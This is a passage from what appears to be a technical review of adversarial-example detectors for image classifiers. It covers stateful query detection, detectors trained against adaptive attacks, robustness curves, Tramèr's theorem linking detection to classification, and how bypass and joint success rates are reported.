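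Restarts also take time, because they help only after the detector has deleted its record of the previous run. QPA does this every 24 hours, so 15 runs would take about two weeks. That is far less than the 1,092 days estimated for Blacklight, partly because a DazzlePatch attacker continues after a rejection instead of waiting for the next reset.

The number of flagged queries matters if the operator bans accounts. Square beat DazzlePatch against QPA in every comparison, but in the first run QPA flagged 17% of Square's queries and only 2.6% of DazzlePatch's. Over 700 queries, that is about 121 flags compared with 18. If the attacker lost an account with each flag, DazzlePatch would lose far fewer accounts for each image attempted. An attacker may also spread queries over several accounts and hide them among ordinary queries, a case that *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks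 with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) includes in its threat model.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on what ordinary users send. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German traffic signs and counted how often it matched a sign to one of a different class. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 lowered the rate from 99.5% to 73% for signs showing a speed limit of 80, and from 16% to 0.5% for stop signs. These errors are worse than refusals, because AdvQDet returns the answer for the matched image, which may be the wrong speed limit. At either threshold, a low attack success rate would be of little use to a traffic-sign service.

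In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and can submit it just once, so the detector has no similar earlier query to match it with. The Blacklight paper states that its detector cannot stop such attacks and suggests combining it with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several models. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, this combination reduced the success rate of one transfer attack to 0%. Feng and colleagues did not include transfer attacks in their study, and Ali and colleagues note that nobody has yet systematically tested stateful detectors against them.

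## Detectors trained against evasion: a verifier from 2026

Many of the detectors in the earlier sections learned from standard adversarial examples, or from natural images alone. They failed when attackers searched for examples that also fooled the detector, because those examples were unlike any the detectors had learned to reject. Designers can instead attack a detector during training and teach it to reject the examples that the attack produces. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this in November 2026 with a second network that checks the classifier's label. Under L∞ attacks on both networks, 51% to 57% of the examples that fooled the classifier also passed the check, compared with 97% to 100% for four simpler detectors. Under an L2 attack, about 95% passed on two of the three datasets.

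### Attacking the detector during training

Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017. At each step, their attacker changes the image by

α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇L) + σ · sign(∇L_D) ]

L is the classifier's loss, and L_D is the detector's loss, which rises as the detector becomes less likely to flag the input. The weight σ, between 0 and 1, sets the detector's share of each step. With σ = 0.3, a pixel moves by α if the two gradients have the same sign at that pixel, and by 0.4α in the direction of the classifier's gradient if the signs differ. The step uses only the signs of the gradients, so their magnitudes don't affect it.

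On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255 and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, this attack cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and the original detector did little better than guessing. Metzen and colleagues then trained a new detector on examples generated anew for each batch, with σ drawn at random. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tried, although the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

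Later designers reported similar recoveries. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), an adapted attack cut the detection rate to 50.67%, and five more epochs of training raised it to 95.74%. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) also describes detectors as robust after training on attacked activations. A recovery means little unless the attacker can also attack the retrained detector. The retrained logit detector of Hosseini and colleagues, for instance, caught most old mimicry examples but very few new ones.

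Lapid and colleagues, who call their method RADAR, did attack their retrained detectors again, and reported the best results of all. At 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, orthogonal descent had a joint success rate of 0.2%. The attacker's loss soon stopped falling and stayed orders of magnitude higher than before retraining, which Lapid and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. A stuck search would produce the same curve, and would also explain why the attack generally succeeded less often with larger budgets. The attack used steps of 0.03, nearly half of the 16/255 budget used in training, so it may have been too coarse to find small weaknesses.

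### An independent attack

The only independent attack on a detector trained this way appears to be by Tramèr and colleagues. They attacked the system from *GAT* (Yin and colleagues, 2019), which has one detector per class. The dog detector, for example, learns to accept real dogs and to reject pictures of other things that an attacker has altered to make it accept them. In one version, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it. Another version, with no separate classifier, picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

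To test the version with a classifier, Yin and colleagues had used an attack that wasted effort. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. For example, if the classifier said "dog" but the frog detector had the highest score, the attack raised the frog score, which the system would not check.

For each of the nine wrong labels, Tramèr's group made the classifier output that label and then raised the score of the label's detector. They kept the best result. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, the joint success rate rose from 70% to 89%. A similar attack on the version without a classifier raised the rate from 45% to 63%.

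The remaining robustness is probably real, because an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts reduced it by only about one more percentage point. However, it was no better than a defender could get by training the classifier on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest improving the defence by training the detector for the true class to keep its score high on altered images. In the original defence, only the detectors for wrong classes were trained on such images, to give them low scores.

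### A second network that checks the label

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train their second network, the verifier, to recover the true label of altered images. It starts as a copy of the classifier, which stays fixed and still supplies the system's answer. The verifier only determines whether the system accepts that answer.

For a training image x with true label y, they choose a wrong label t and search for an altered image x′ that does the following:

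minimise L(f, x′, t) − L(V, x′, y) + 0.05 · G(x′, t), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here f is the classifier and V is the verifier. Lowering the first term makes the classifier choose class t. The second term favours images for which the verifier assigns a low probability to the true label. G is a penalty that is small when the classifier's hidden activations resemble those for natural images of class t. The search takes seven PGD steps of 2/255 each.

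G relies on what Vashagh and Razavi-Far call activation signatures. For each class, they select up to 256 late-layer activations that best separate natural images of that class from adversarial examples aimed at it. They record each activation's median and spread on the natural images. Suppose one activation has a median of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5 on natural images of dogs. A value of 2.3 is 0.6 spreads from the median and adds 0.6²/2 = 0.18 to the image's distance from "dog", before averaging. A value of 4.0 is 4 spreads away and adds 3.5 rather than 4²/2 = 8, because the amount added grows linearly for large deviations.

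G combines this distance with a measure of whether the image is closer to class t than to the other classes. It compares both with their usual values for natural images, so it also penalizes an image that is too typical. The logit mimicry examples of Hosseini and colleagues may have been too typical in this way.

The verifier then learns by minimising

L(V, x, y) + 1.5 · L(V, x′, y) + 0.5 · KL( f(x) ‖ V(x) )

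The first two terms teach the verifier to assign the true label to both the natural image and its altered version. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verifier's probabilities for the natural image differ from the classifier's. Including this term is a form of knowledge distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, and it helps the verifier stay accurate on natural images.

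The search for training examples doesn't quite match the task of evading the detector. It rewards any image that the verifier mislabels, whatever the wrong label. If the classifier labels an altered image of a cat "dog" and the verifier labels it "frog", the image counts as a success in the search, but the finished system would probably reject it. Training on examples that push both networks towards the same wrong label might produce a stronger verifier.

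### When the system rejects an image

The system no longer needs the signatures after training. It runs each network once and computes the anomaly score

A(x) = 1 − V(x)ₚ

where p is the label the classifier chose and V(x)ₚ is the verifier's probability for it. If the classifier says "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" 30%, the score is 0.70. Each label's threshold is the 95th percentile for held-out natural images, so the system might accept a score of 0.70 for one label and reject it for another. If fewer than 20 held-out images received a label, that label gets a threshold based on all of them.

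The verifier is less accurate than the classifier:

| Natural test images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 93.4% | 96.1% | 73.4% |
| Verifier accuracy | 85.7% | 93.2% | 68.3% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 5.1% | 5.3% |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes with relatively few labelled examples.

The verifier's errors help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the two networks' accuracies differ by 7.7 points, so they must disagree on at least 7.7% of natural images. The system rejects only 5.6% of these images, so it accepts some for which the verifier ranks a different label first. An attacker may therefore succeed even if the verifier doesn't rank the wrong label first, as long as it gives that label enough probability.

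On CIFAR-10, using the classifier and verifier together gives higher accuracy on natural images than using the verifier alone. Even if the classifier had labelled every rejected image correctly, the system would still accept and correctly label 87.9% of natural images. The verifier alone would label 85.7% correctly, without rejecting any.

### Bypass rates

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked both networks together. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, whose examples they refined with 80 further PGD steps aimed at the detector as well. The table gives bypass rates, averaged over three training runs:

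| Attack | Budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD | L∞, 8/255 | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, refined | L∞, 8/255 | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner style | L2, 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Each run used 1,000 successful targeted examples, 100 for each target label. With a sample that size, chance can move a rate near 57% by about three points in either direction. A bypass rate leaves out failed attempts to fool the classifier, but these were rare, since the attacks reached their target label at least 96.4% of the time.

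The verifier was trained only against PGD, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that it learned something common to different L∞ attacks. The evidence for this is weak, because APGD is closely related to PGD and the refined AutoAttack examples also had PGD as their last step. Tramèr and colleagues warn that very similar attacks are unlikely to give very different results.

Each example also had only one target label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could try all nine, as Tramèr's group did against the class detectors, and would probably succeed on more images.

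The L2 attack removed nearly all the protection on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the system rejected only 4.4% of the adversarial examples, compared with 5.6% of natural images, although the AUC was still 0.65. An L2 budget of 3.0 and an L∞ budget of 8/255 allow different amounts of change, so the type of attack may not be the only reason the two attacks' results differ.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also describe a direct L2 version of PGD with the same budget but publish no numbers for it. It is therefore unclear whether it would do better than the Carlini–Wagner-style attack, particularly on STL-10, where that attack did worse than the L∞ attacks.

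### Simpler detectors under direct attack

For comparison, they attacked four simpler detectors, each through its own score. Maximum softmax probability rejects images that the classifier labels with low confidence. The energy score combines all the logits into one number. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far hidden activations lie from those typical of a class, relative to their usual variation. The last detector applies logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to activations. PGD at 8/255 had these bypass rates:

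| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activation classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

Maximum softmax probability is an especially easy detector to evade, because its score improves as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, therefore hardly conflict. They conflict more with the verifier, because the attacker must also fool a network trained to resist changes to the input. The comparison includes no other detector trained against evasion, such as RADAR or the class detectors of Yin and colleagues, so it can't show whether the verifier improves on them.

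### Adversarial training does most of the work

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of their method to measure what each contributes. When they removed training on examples that attack the verifier, the AUC on CIFAR-10 under PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.01, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing distillation left the AUC about the same but reduced the verifier's accuracy on natural images.

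Removing the signatures improved detection. On CIFAR-10, the bypass rate under PGD fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, and the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.83. In matched runs on SVHN, the bypass rate fell from 56.4% to 53.2%. Under the L2 attack, the signatures made almost no difference to the bypass rate.

The signatures made the verifier more accurate on natural images, mainly on CIFAR-10. They may have weakened detection by making the training examples less challenging, because an attack with only seven steps also had to imitate activations. A defender who cares most about L∞ attacks would do better without the signatures, which give the method its name.

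### GraphRectify and other recent detectors

In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far presented GraphRectify, a detector that a defender can keep when switching classifiers. A new classifier has different hidden activations, so GraphRectify trains a small part to translate them and leaves the rest of the detector unchanged.

The detector summarises four stages of the classifier as lists of 128 numbers, called nodes, and measures how similar these are to each other. A small graph neural network, which lets each node's values influence the others, turns the result into a probability that the image is adversarial. To move the detector, the operator runs the old and new classifiers on the same image. For each stage, a small network compares the new node v with the old node u and computes a correction:

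v′ = v + 0.1 · tanh( R(v, u) )

R is the learned correction, and tanh limits each of its values to between −1 and 1, so no value of the new node changes by more than 0.1. The old classifier has to keep running after the move, which adds computation to every check.

When attacks targeted the classifier and detector together, the transferred detector had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a new detector trained from scratch and 0.299 for the old one reused without adaptation. With only 1% of the training data for the new classifier, the detector trained from scratch did better, at 0.789 compared with 0.764 for the transferred one.

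GraphRectify's AUC is higher than the verifier's 0.79 to 0.81 under PGD, although its training examples attacked only the classifier. That is surprising, because the verifier's AUC fell almost to zero without training against evasion. The results for the individual attacks suggest that the searches were weak:

| Attack on GraphRectify | Steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
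| Carlini–Wagner style, L∞ | 40 | 0.885 |
| APGD style | 100 | 0.912 |

The detector did better as the number of attack steps increased, even though longer attacks should find images that are at least as hard to detect. Because the weights on the two goals were fixed, the longer attacks may have favored fooling the classifier over evading the detector. The study reports no bypass rate or false positive rate, so its results cannot be converted into the measures used for the verifier.

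Other recent detectors are also not trained against evasion. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on PGD examples that also recognised examples from other attacks, including AutoAttack. This result measures how well the detector generalises to other attacks on the classifier, not how well it resists attacks on itself.

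RLT, a detector by Yun and colleagues, learns only from natural images. Under the weighted-sum attack, allowing a false positive rate of 25% instead of 5% raised its robust accuracy to between 44% and 54%. BEYOND and another earlier detector reached about 19% under the same attack and false positive rate.

To check for gradient masking, Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, an attack that uses queries instead of gradients. It cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, while the system with RLT kept a robust accuracy of 97.6%. But SimBA used only the classifier's outputs and was not set up to lower RLT's score. A more informative check would give the attacker that score too, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their replica of SafetyNet.

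No one appears to have published an independent attack on the verifier, GraphRectify, RLT or RADAR. The code for the verifier and RLT is public, so other researchers could attack the original systems without rebuilding them.

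## How perturbation size trades against detection

Researchers usually test a detector by measuring either the mean distortion needed to evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did, or the success rate of evasion within a fixed perturbation budget, as Bryniarski and colleagues did. The two measures can rank the same pair of detectors differently because each reduces the curve of success rate against perturbation size to a single number.

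### One curve behind both questions

For an image x with true label y, let d(x) be the length of the smallest change that fools the classifier and gets past the detector:

d(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≤ φ

The best possible joint success rate at a budget ε, written S(ε), is the share of images with d(x) ≤ ε. A fixed-budget test estimates the height of this curve at one point. The mean distortion is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

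mean of d(x) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − S(ε)) dε

Suppose evading detector A takes a distortion of 1.0 on every image, while evading detector B takes 0.2 on half of the images and 1.8 on the rest. The mean distortion is 1.0 for both. With a distortion budget of 0.5, attackers evade A on no images and B on half of them. With a budget of 1.2, they evade A on every image but still evade B on only half.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposes reporting each classifier's whole robustness curve across perturbation budgets, because the more robust of two classifiers at one budget may be the less robust at another. Two curves can cross any number of times. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, some classifier does better than another at every budget on the first list and worse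 at every budget on the second. It also gives an example in which the curves cross when perturbations are measured in L2 but not in L∞.

The curves also cross in practice. Scionis, Melis and colleagues measured the curves of 30 classifiers trained to resist attack in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking. All ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places under L∞. But they saw only one pair cross at an L∞ budget larger than the standard one, so most of the L∞ changes probably came at smaller budgets.

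One proposed index is based on the area under each classifier's robustness curve, which removes the need to choose a budget. Detectors A and B would tie on it, though, so like mean distortion, it can hide differences between detectors.

The curve of attack success against perturbation size also changes with the detector's threshold. Against dense layer analysis, the better attack by Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded between 44% and 100% of the time, depending on the perturbation budget and the threshold. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that the detector stops most attacks or that it stops none.

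### Drawing the curve

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, explains how to get a curve from each kind of attack. An attack that looks for the smallest change returns one distance per image, and sorting these distances gives the curve. For an attack with a fixed budget, the researcher can either rerun it at each budget or use binary search to find the smallest budget that works for each image, as in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

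An attack may miss a smaller change that would also work, so the measured distance is at least the true minimum d(x), and the measured success rate is at most the true rate S(ε). Scionis and colleagues reduce this error by running several attacks on each image and keeping the smallest distance found. With 12,000 passes through the model per image, their combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best curve they could find on 12 of 13 new classifiers under L2 and 10 of 13 under L∞.

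The curve should also reach 100% eventually, since an attacker with no limit on perturbation size can always succeed. If it levels off at 80%, the search has failed on the remaining images.

### When a larger budget exposes the attacker

S(ε) can never fall as the perturbation budget ε grows, so the guide treats a falling success rate, like the one Lapid and colleagues measured, as a sign of a flawed attack. A larger budget usually helps an adaptive attacker, because an image that fools both the classifier and the detector may lie further from the original than one that fools only the classifier.

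A larger perturbation budget can make an attack easier to detect if the attacker ignores the detector. PGD keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label for as long as its steps and budget allow. Suppose a detector accepts images whose top class leads by 2 to 12 in logits, the usual range for natural images. At a budget of 0.01, PGD might reach a lead of 6 and pass. At 0.03, it might reach a lead of 30 and be rejected. The noise test of Roth and colleagues caught standard PGD examples largely because of such large leads, and SafetyNet also reports that confident wrong labels are easier to detect. However, high-confidence examples more easily evade other detectors, including feature squeezing.

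Binary search can miss the smallest successful budget here, because it assumes that an attack which fails at one budget also fails at every smaller one. In the example, the attack fails at 0.03, so a search that began there would move on to larger budgets and never try 0.01.

An attacker who can check whether the detector accepts an image can run the attack at several budgets and keep any result that passes. Suppose that the joint success rate is 55% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, and that half of the images that succeed at 8/255 fail at 4/255. Keeping the better result for each image raises the rate to 65% without using the detector's gradient. A defender who reported only the 20% would overstate the detector's strength, because that rate reflects the attacker's excess confidence.

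### Converting between norms

Comparing budgets in different norms requires the number of values in an image, n. For any change δ,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The right-hand side becomes an equality when every value changes by the same amount, and the left-hand side when only one value changes. For colour images, this gives:

| Image size | Values (n) | Longest L2 change within L∞ 8/255 | Change per value if an L2 change of 3.0 is spread evenly |
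|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 13.8/255 |
| 96 × 96 | 27,648 | 5.22 | 4.6/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 2.0/255 |

The same L∞ budget permits a larger L2 change on a larger image, while a fixed L2 budget allows less change per pixel when spread over the whole image. Standard budgets don't correct for this. On CIFAR-10 they are usually 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, although the first permits an L2 change more than three times as large as the second.

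The conversion may help explain why Vashagh and Razavi-Far's L2 attack, with a budget of 3.0, got past the verifier far more often than the L∞ attacks did on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but less often on STL-10.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, every change within the L∞ limit of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an L2 attacker with a limit of 3.0 can make any change the L∞ attacker can, and many larger ones. Even when spread equally across all values, a change of length 3.0 moves each value by 13.8/255, well above the 8/255 used in the verifier's training.

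STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels. At that size, changing every value by the full L∞ budget gives an L2 norm of 5.2, which exceeds the L2 budget. An L2 attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only 4.6/255, and must concentrate it in fewer pixels to exceed the changes the verifier was trained on. A lower bypass rate would therefore be unsurprising.

This explanation depends on the image resolution, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't state. Their system took 1.4 milliseconds per STL-10 image and 0.36 per CIFAR-10 image, which suggests that the STL-10 images were larger but doesn't establish their size. If they had shrunk the STL-10 images to 32 by 32, or to any size up to about 55 by 55, the L2 attacker could again have used every perturbation available to the L∞ attacker, and the lower rate would suggest that the L2 attack searched poorly. The datasets also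 differ in other ways, such as the classifier's accuracy on them. Repeating the L2 attack on STL-10 with a budget above 5.2 would test the explanation directly.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Adding a detector may let a classifier withstand perturbations almost twice as large. Suppose a natural picture of a cat and one of a dog are a distance D apart, so the picture halfway between them is D/2 from each. A classifier without a detector has to give the halfway picture one label, so an attacker who can move a picture by D/2 can fool it on at least one of the originals. A detector can reject the halfway picture, and may protect both originals until attackers can move them by almost D.

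Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this factor of two is all that detection can add, if computing time is no object. He treats the classifier and detector as one system that outputs either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on a natural image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Given such a system, he builds a classifier that never rejects. For an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

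1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output that image's label. If there is none, guess.

The new classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on every image x where the original system is robust at distance ε. To prove this, take any x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but by the triangle inequality

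‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system accepts x′ and is robust on x at distance ε, so it also labels x′ correctly. The new classifier therefore outputs the true label in every case, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the system's robust accuracy at ε.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

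The proof holds only if the system accepts the natural image x, so rejecting x counts as an error. A detector that rejects 5% of natural images therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 95%. Without this rule, a system that rejected every input would count as perfectly robust.

A similar argument works in reverse, building a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. Suppose it accepted an altered image x̂, within ε of the original image x, with a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust on x. The detector is only guaranteed to accept natural images on which the classifier is robust, so it may reject others.

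### The cost of the search

Step 2 is difficult because searching for an accepted image means solving a non-convex problem for every rejected input, and no known method is sure to succeed. Gradient descent might often work, since any accepted image within the allowed distance is enough, but the accepted region around x could be tiny. The theorem therefore doesn't give defenders a practical classifier.

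Building a robust classifier from a detector requires no extra training data, because the construction uses the finished detector as it is. Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones. He knows of no way to use extra computation at test time to make classifiers much more robust, though he doesn't prove that none exists. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known, he thinks its designers are more likely to have tested it with too weak an attack than to have made an unnoticed breakthrough in classification.

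The theorem applies only to detectors that examine one image at a time, not to batch detectors or those that monitor a sequence of queries. It also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which the size of an adversarial patch, counted in adjacent altered pixels, does not obey.

### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors. Most of their designers had reported detection and false positive rates instead of robust accuracy, so he used a bound:

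robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false positive rate − missed adversarial examples − errors on natural images

For instance, a CIFAR-10 detector by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues rejected 20% of natural images and missed 19% of adversarial examples, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of natural images. The bound gives a robust accuracy of 56% at an L2 distance of 4.0, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% at 2.0. The bound can count the same image twice, so the designers' claim may be stronger than 56%.

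The table shows nine of his comparisons, including detectors by David Miller and colleagues and by Susmit Jha and colleagues:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
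| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. Most of the designers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector. Raghuram's group used an adaptive attack, but also claimed at least 74% on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. At that distance, an attacker could swap one real digit for another.

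Roth's and Jha's detectors were the two exceptions. Roth's claim looked modest by this standard, yet attackers later reduced the test's detection rate to zero by copying the logits of natural inputs. The check can expose an implausible claim, but a detector that passes it may still be easy to evade.

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, so a weak attack can't inflate their results. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier Tramèr lists had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 for classifiers and 16/255 for detectors, the figures were 33% and 32%. The close match supports the factor of two between the distances for detection and classification, although Tramèr gives this evidence less weight because unlimited computation could plausibly improve certification.

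### Comparison with current classifiers

The best robust classifiers have improved since then. In April 2026, the top robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was 73.7% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from 66.6% for the best entry from 2021. A similar gain at other distances would close the gap for Feinman's detector but not for Miller's or Raghuram's. The top classifier trained on 300 million synthetic images, which fits Tramèr's view that data matters, although producing such data also takes computing power.

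The 2026 verifier easily passes the check. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the bound at 8/255 is 100% − 5.6% − 57.2% − 6.6%, or about 31%. The figure could be as high as 42% after allowing for double counting and failed attacks. The theorem then implies that a classifier with similar accuracy exists at 4/255. This is unremarkable, because the best classifier on the leaderboard exceeds 73% at 8/255.

A defender concerned only with L∞ attacks might therefore do better without the verifier. A ResNet-18 on the leaderboard, the same type of network that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used, reaches 52.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 without extra training data. The verifier's advantage is accuracy on natural images, since the classifier it protects labels 93.4% of them correctly, compared with 85.7% for the leaderboard's ResNet-18.

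Some high robust accuracies fall once all errors are counted. BEYOND reports 94.5% at 8/255 with an adversarially trained classifier, but this figure leaves out false positives, which lower it by 5 points. Classifiers of this kind also commonly mislabel 6% to 15% of natural images, which leaves between 75% and 84%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in 2021 reached about 79% at that perturbation size without outside data, so the claim is strong but not implausible.

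## What a reported bypass rate shows

One of the attacks on SafetyNet had a joint success rate of 19% and a bypass rate of 63% on the same altered images. The joint rate is a share of all the images attacked, while the bypass rate is a share of only those that fooled the classifier. A reader who sees just one of the two can badly misjudge the detector. The reader also needs to know how the researchers set the threshold, how many images they attacked and how strong their attack was.

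### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Counted over | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint success rate | All attacked images | Whether failed attempts failed at the classifier or at the detector |
| Bypass rate | Images that fooled the classifier | How often the attack fooled the classifier |
| SR@N | All attacked images, at a false positive rate of N% | The same as the joint success rate, and results at other thresholds |
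| Detection rate at 1% or 5% false positives | Usually images that fooled the classifier | How often the attack fooled the classifier |
| AUC | All pairs of one adversarial and one natural image | Results at the threshold in use |

SR@N and the detection rate at a stated false positive rate have the advantage of fixing the threshold, but the choice of rate matters. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector catches 90% of these. Out of a million inputs, 100 are adversarial and the detector catches 90. It also rejects about 50,000 natural inputs at a 5% false positive rate, or about 10,000 at 1%. An operator who can tolerate only 10,000 false positives learns little from SR@5, because more attacks get through at the stricter limit.

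A detector can have a high AUC even when it rejects no adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker lowers each image's score only until the detector accepts it, so that every adversarial example scores higher than 94% of natural images and lower than the other 6%. The AUC is 0.94, but a threshold that rejects 5% of natural images rejects none of the adversarial examples. The 2026 verifier's AUC of 0.65 under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 was a milder case of this problem.

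The same example shows why an attacker has to rerun the attack for each threshold. If the operator moved the threshold to a 10% false positive rate, the detector would reject all of those adversarial examples. But the attacker had stopped early, and might have lowered the scores further against the stricter threshold.

Carlini and Wagner also warn against reporting only a detector's accuracy, the share of all inputs it judges correctly. On equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false positives has the same accuracy, 60%, as one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of natural images.

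### Why the attacks on SafetyNet failed

In a supplement, Lu and colleagues list all four possible outcomes for each attack on the classifier and detector together. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack had these results against SafetyNet without its ratio rule:

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier gives the wrong label | 18.70% | 10.90% |
| Classifier still gives the right label | 51.16% | 19.23% |

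The attack fooled the classifier on only 29.60% of images, with 18.70% getting past the detector and 10.90% being caught. The bypass rate is 18.70 / 29.60, or about 63%. Of the 81% of attempts that failed, only about one in seven fooled the classifier and were then stopped by the detector, while the rest never changed the label.

The same calculation for the other CIFAR-10 attacks changes how SafetyNet compares with the subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues:

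| Attack | SafetyNet: fooled classifier | SafetyNet: joint success | SafetyNet: bypass | Subnetwork: fooled classifier | Subnetwork: joint success | Subnetwork: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 39.5% | 19.7% | 50.0% | 61.5% | 20.7% | 33.7% |
| L2 | 29.6% | 18.7% | 63.2% | 39.4% | 12.3% | 31.2% |
| One-step | 24.8% | 6.9% | 27.7% | 25.4% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| DeepFool | 96.2% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 100% |

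The subnetwork had a lower bypass rate than the other detector against every attack except DeepFool, but the two did about equally well against the L0 attack when measured by joint success.

The bypass rate also depends on how the attack is set up. An attacker who gives the detector more weight in the search will usually change fewer labels, but more of the images whose labels do change will get past the detector. The bypass rate then rises even if the attack as a whole has become worse. The few images that still fool the classifier may also be unusually easy to attack, so the 63% might not hold for the rest.

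On ImageNet, the L2 attack had a higher joint success rate against SafetyNet, 26.4%, but its bypass rate was only 28% because it fooled the classifier on 95.3% of images. SafetyNet's detector therefore stopped a much larger share of misclassified images on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Someone comparing only the joint rates would wrongly conclude that it worked better on CIFAR-10.

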